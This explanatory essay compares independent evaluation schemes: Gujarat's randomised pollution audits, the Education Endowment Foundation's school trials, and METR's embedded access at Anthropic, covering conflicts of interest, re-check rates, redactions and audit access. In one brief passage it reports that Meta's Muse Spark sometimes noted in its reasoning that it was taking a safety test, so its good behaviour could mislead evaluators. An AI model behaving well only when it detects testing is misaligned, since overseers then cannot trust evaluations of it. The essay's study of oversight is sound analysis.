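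$$\Delta_p = \frac{a_p - b_p}{s_p}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{\bar\Delta_{\text{water}} + \bar\Delta_{\text{air}}}{2}$$

The second formula averages the errors for water and air separately and gives the two averages equal weight. If an auditor reported 80, the re-check reading was 100, and the standard deviation was 40, the auditor's error on that pollutant would be −0.5. Low readings make the factory look cleaner, so here the evaluator gap is the re-check reading minus the audit reading.

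At the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to factories still under the old system, without warning the auditors.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings compared with the re-checks | 0.30 SD too low | 0.09 to 0.15 SD too low |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |
| Pollution about six months after the last audits | Baseline | 0.21 SD lower |

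The new system's first two figures come from subtracting the estimated improvements of 0.15 to 0.21 SD and 23 percentage points. Under the old system, false readings clustered just below the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same firm's reports under each system. Lack of skill therefore can't explain the false readings, because the same firms reported pollution more accurately when a favorable report no longer helped them keep a client.

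Better auditing reduced pollution as well as making the reported readings more accurate. A separate survey of factories in both groups measured the fall in pollution, so the result doesn't depend on the auditors' honesty. The dirtiest factories cut their emissions the most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so these factories had the most to fear from an honest audit.

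### Which part of the reform did the work

Nobody knows how much each of the four changes contributed, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, which is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it. In their account, an auditor with a higher fee and no re-checks can keep the money and invent the readings. Re-checks do little if factories still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency still win clients. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

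Judging by the fees, money alone wasn't enough to deter cheating. The researchers estimate that visiting the factory and analysing the samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not taking them. In the second year, an honest auditor in the top half would keep 26,500 rupees (52,500 − 26,000), while one who invented readings and landed in the bottom quarter would keep 35,000, so cheating still paid better in the short run. Fear of losing the licence, or future assignments, was probably a large part of what kept auditors honest. The researchers have some evidence that accuracy pay helped separately, but it doesn't come from the randomised comparison.

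The old system already had term limits and the threat of disqualification, but 29% of readings were still false, so a rule against false reports does little unless someone repeats the measurements.

Re-checking one reading in five was enough partly because each auditor had many chances to get caught. If each factory had an independent 20% chance of a re-check, a team with 15 factories would avoid any re-check with probability $0.8^{15}$, or about 3.5%. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that publishes four major reports a year would avoid any re-check that year with probability $0.8^4$, or about 41%. Someone would have to re-check most of its reports to get the same deterrent.

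Strobl and Xia, as cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared credit ratings for the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. In Buenos Aires, higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

Pollution readings are easier to re-check than most claims about a product, because a second engineer can measure the same pipe again. The researchers warn that their results may not carry over to other sectors. The experiment may also understate what the reform achieved. Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, and they would have had more reason to do so when auditors reported honestly.

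### England's Education Endowment Foundation

The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) has made most of these changes routine for English school programmes. According to Nevill's *Do EEF trials meet the new ‘gold standard’?*, the foundation keeps a panel of independent evaluators. For each trial, it reviews candidates for conflicts of interest and appoints one by competitive tender. The evaluator must approve the main test, which must be broad and closely related to national examinations. The foundation publishes the plan before the trial and the findings afterwards, whatever they are.

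According to Nevill's *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?*, Durham University then re-analyses every headline result. This checks the statistics but not the testing itself, so it is a weaker check than repeating the tests.

These rules deal with problems that were common elsewhere. Nevill cites a review of 27 mathematics trials, all of which met the What Works Clearinghouse's standards. In 12 of them, an author had ties to the curriculum's developer, and in five, the developer had designed the test.

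Two evaluations fell through because the developer wouldn't accept an independent evaluator. If developers refuse when they expect poor results, the published results will look slightly too good. But two refusals are few compared with the 121 evaluations the foundation had commissioned by then.

*Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) reviews 82 of the foundation's trials and 59 from a US government centre with similar rules, covering 1.2 million pupils in total. The average effect was small, at 0.06 SD, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.08. The median effect in the foundation's own trials was 0.01 SD, so half of them found practically no benefit or a negative effect.

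Lortie-Forgues and Inglis cite an average of 0.16 SD for randomised education experiments in general. Independence can't be credited with the whole difference, because the two funders' trials also used large, varied groups of pupils and compared programmes with ordinary teaching, which is often quite active. Both choices tend to lower the measured effect, but both funders also pick programmes that look promising, which should raise it. The funders' average of 0.06 SD is about what one would expect if developers' trials had been overstating their programmes' effects, but it can't show by how much.

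The foundation's trials provide some evidence on whether developers deliver programmes better. Its efficacy trials test a programme under ideal conditions, while its effectiveness trials are usually larger and involve less oversight by the developer. Effects were slightly larger in the efficacy trials. Independent evaluators analysed both kinds, so developer bias in the analysis can't explain the difference. Better delivery may explain it, or the programmes may have differed.

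### Independent but imprecise

Lortie-Forgues and Inglis worry that schools can't learn from many of these trials whether a programme works. The 95% intervals were 0.30 SD wide on average. At that width, a trial with the average result would have an interval from −0.09 to 0.21 SD, which is consistent with both a harmful programme and a very good one.

They measured this with a Bayes factor, which says how many times more probable the data would be if the programme worked than if it did nothing:

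$$BF = \frac{\displaystyle\int_0^\infty f(\hat d;\,\delta,\,s)\;2f(\delta;\,0,\,0.2)\,d\delta}{f(\hat d;\,0,\,s)}$$

Here $\hat d$ is the trial's estimate, $s$ its standard error, and $f(x; m, v)$ the height at $x$ of a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $v$. The top line averages over possible true effects $\delta$, which are all positive and more likely to be small than large. By convention, a Bayes factor between 1/3 and 3 is too weak to support either side. For the average trial just described, $\hat d$ is 0.06, $s$ is about 0.077, and the Bayes factor is about 0.7.

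By this standard, 40% of the trials were uninformative, 38% supported no effect and 23% supported a benefit (percentages are rounded). If a programme's true effect was 0.06 SD, the median trial had only a 17% chance of detecting it.

Nevill, then the foundation's head of evaluation, objected to the word "uninformative". A trial also reports on costs, how well schools delivered the programme and usually at least one other outcome. Since the comparison is with ordinary teaching, a null result may mean that both approaches worked equally well, and the school can then choose the cheaper one. Nevill also pointed out that a precise estimate can still be wrong if many pupils drop out.

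The practical objection was that the trials would have to be very large. Nevill calculated that reliably detecting an effect of 0.05 SD would take more than 800 schools, so the foundation could afford far fewer trials and the developers might struggle to deliver the programme well in so many places. Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD would take about 200 schools, which is still a very large trial.

These are good reasons not to run every trial at that scale, but they don't support Nevill's further statement that all of the foundation's trials are informative under a better definition. A school learns little about whether a programme raises attainment from an interval of −0.09 to 0.21, however well the evaluator described its delivery. Independent but imprecise trials are most useful when pooled, and the average over 141 of them has a margin of only 0.02 SD. Pooling would not have removed the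 error if every developer had biased its results in the same direction.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

The AI developer Anthropic has started to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks.

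METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto a report. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides which material falls within them.

The arrangement compares with the other two like this:

| Decision | Gujarat after the reform | EEF trials | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting the evaluator | Random assignment | Foundation, by competition | Anthropic |
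| Paying | Central pool | Foundation | METR's donors, while AI companies supply model access |
| Choosing the measure | Regulator's fixed list of pollutants | Evaluator approves a broad test | METR |
| Granting access | Three visits on dates known in advance | All the trial data | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams |
| Publishing | Auditor reports to the regulator | Foundation publishes everything | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
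| Checking the evaluator | Random re-checks by engineers | Second analysis at Durham | No announced re-check by anyone with equal access |

METR does well on access and reasonably well on payment. It does worst on selection and checking, two of the four things the Gujarat experiment changed.

A developer in a similar arrangement might also want the right to delay publication. A short delay to fix a security flaw is harmless, but a delay until after a launch could leave customers with only the developer's results when they are deciding whether to buy.

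Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Having several evaluators provides a re-check only if at least two of them examine the same claim without seeing each other's conclusions.

### Redactions in practice

A developer's right to redact can limit what an independent evaluator publishes. METR's first results from Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examine how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

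This may be a legitimate reason. A method that greatly speeds up AI research would be valuable to rivals, and some people would consider its spread dangerous in itself. But when the subject is a company's most valuable secret, categories that seem narrow in advance can cover most of the evidence.

METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It used that right and listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that the conclusion rests on material they can't see, which is better than an unexplained gap. They still have to trust METR's interpretation of that material, and METR says much of it could plausibly be read in several ways.

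The access revealed an estimate that the public version of a company document had left out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company considered this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

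If the factor was 1.97, the public statement that it was "not yet" 2 was accurate. But a lower factor is more reassuring here, and "not yet" 2 suggests a number further below 2 than 1.97. An outsider with only the public report could not have noticed the gap between the wording and the figure.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. METR (2026) covers the part of the February 2026 report on AI automating research. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated changes to the public version of the report. It also explained how the two reviews differ. Publishing both is useful because readers can see whether the developer changed its argument or the evaluator changed its mind.

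### Access against distance

The argument for giving evaluators inside access is that much of the evidence about an AI model isn't visible from outside. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, object to audits in which the auditor can only send a model requests and read its replies. Such an auditor can show that a fault exists by finding an example, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the fault is absent. With access to the model's internal workings, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently, study what produces a reply, and retrain the model to check for hidden dangerous abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the developer's documents, training data and test results, so that they know where to look.

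Their argument is strongest for claims that a model is safe. Meta's Muse Spark sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was taking a safety test. An evaluator who saw only its final answers would have recorded the good behaviour but missed the reason for it. Evaluators can usually check a claim that a model can solve mathematics problems just by sending it the problems.

Evaluators can also have partial access without working inside the company. For a 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, the company gave METR (2025) existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. An evaluator with this kind of access learns a lot but mostly sees what the developer thought to provide, while one who can use the company's internal tools can also search for information directly.

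Working closely with a company may make an evaluator less willing to criticise it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

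Revocation is the hardest of these points to answer, because Anthropic granted the access voluntarily. The company has less financial influence. Donations fund METR, which reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But METR still relies on AI companies for access to their unreleased models and internal records. An evaluator that wants access again has a reason to soften its criticism, much as Gujarat's auditors did when they wanted to keep a client.

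A government could weaken that reason by giving evaluators a legal right of access. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
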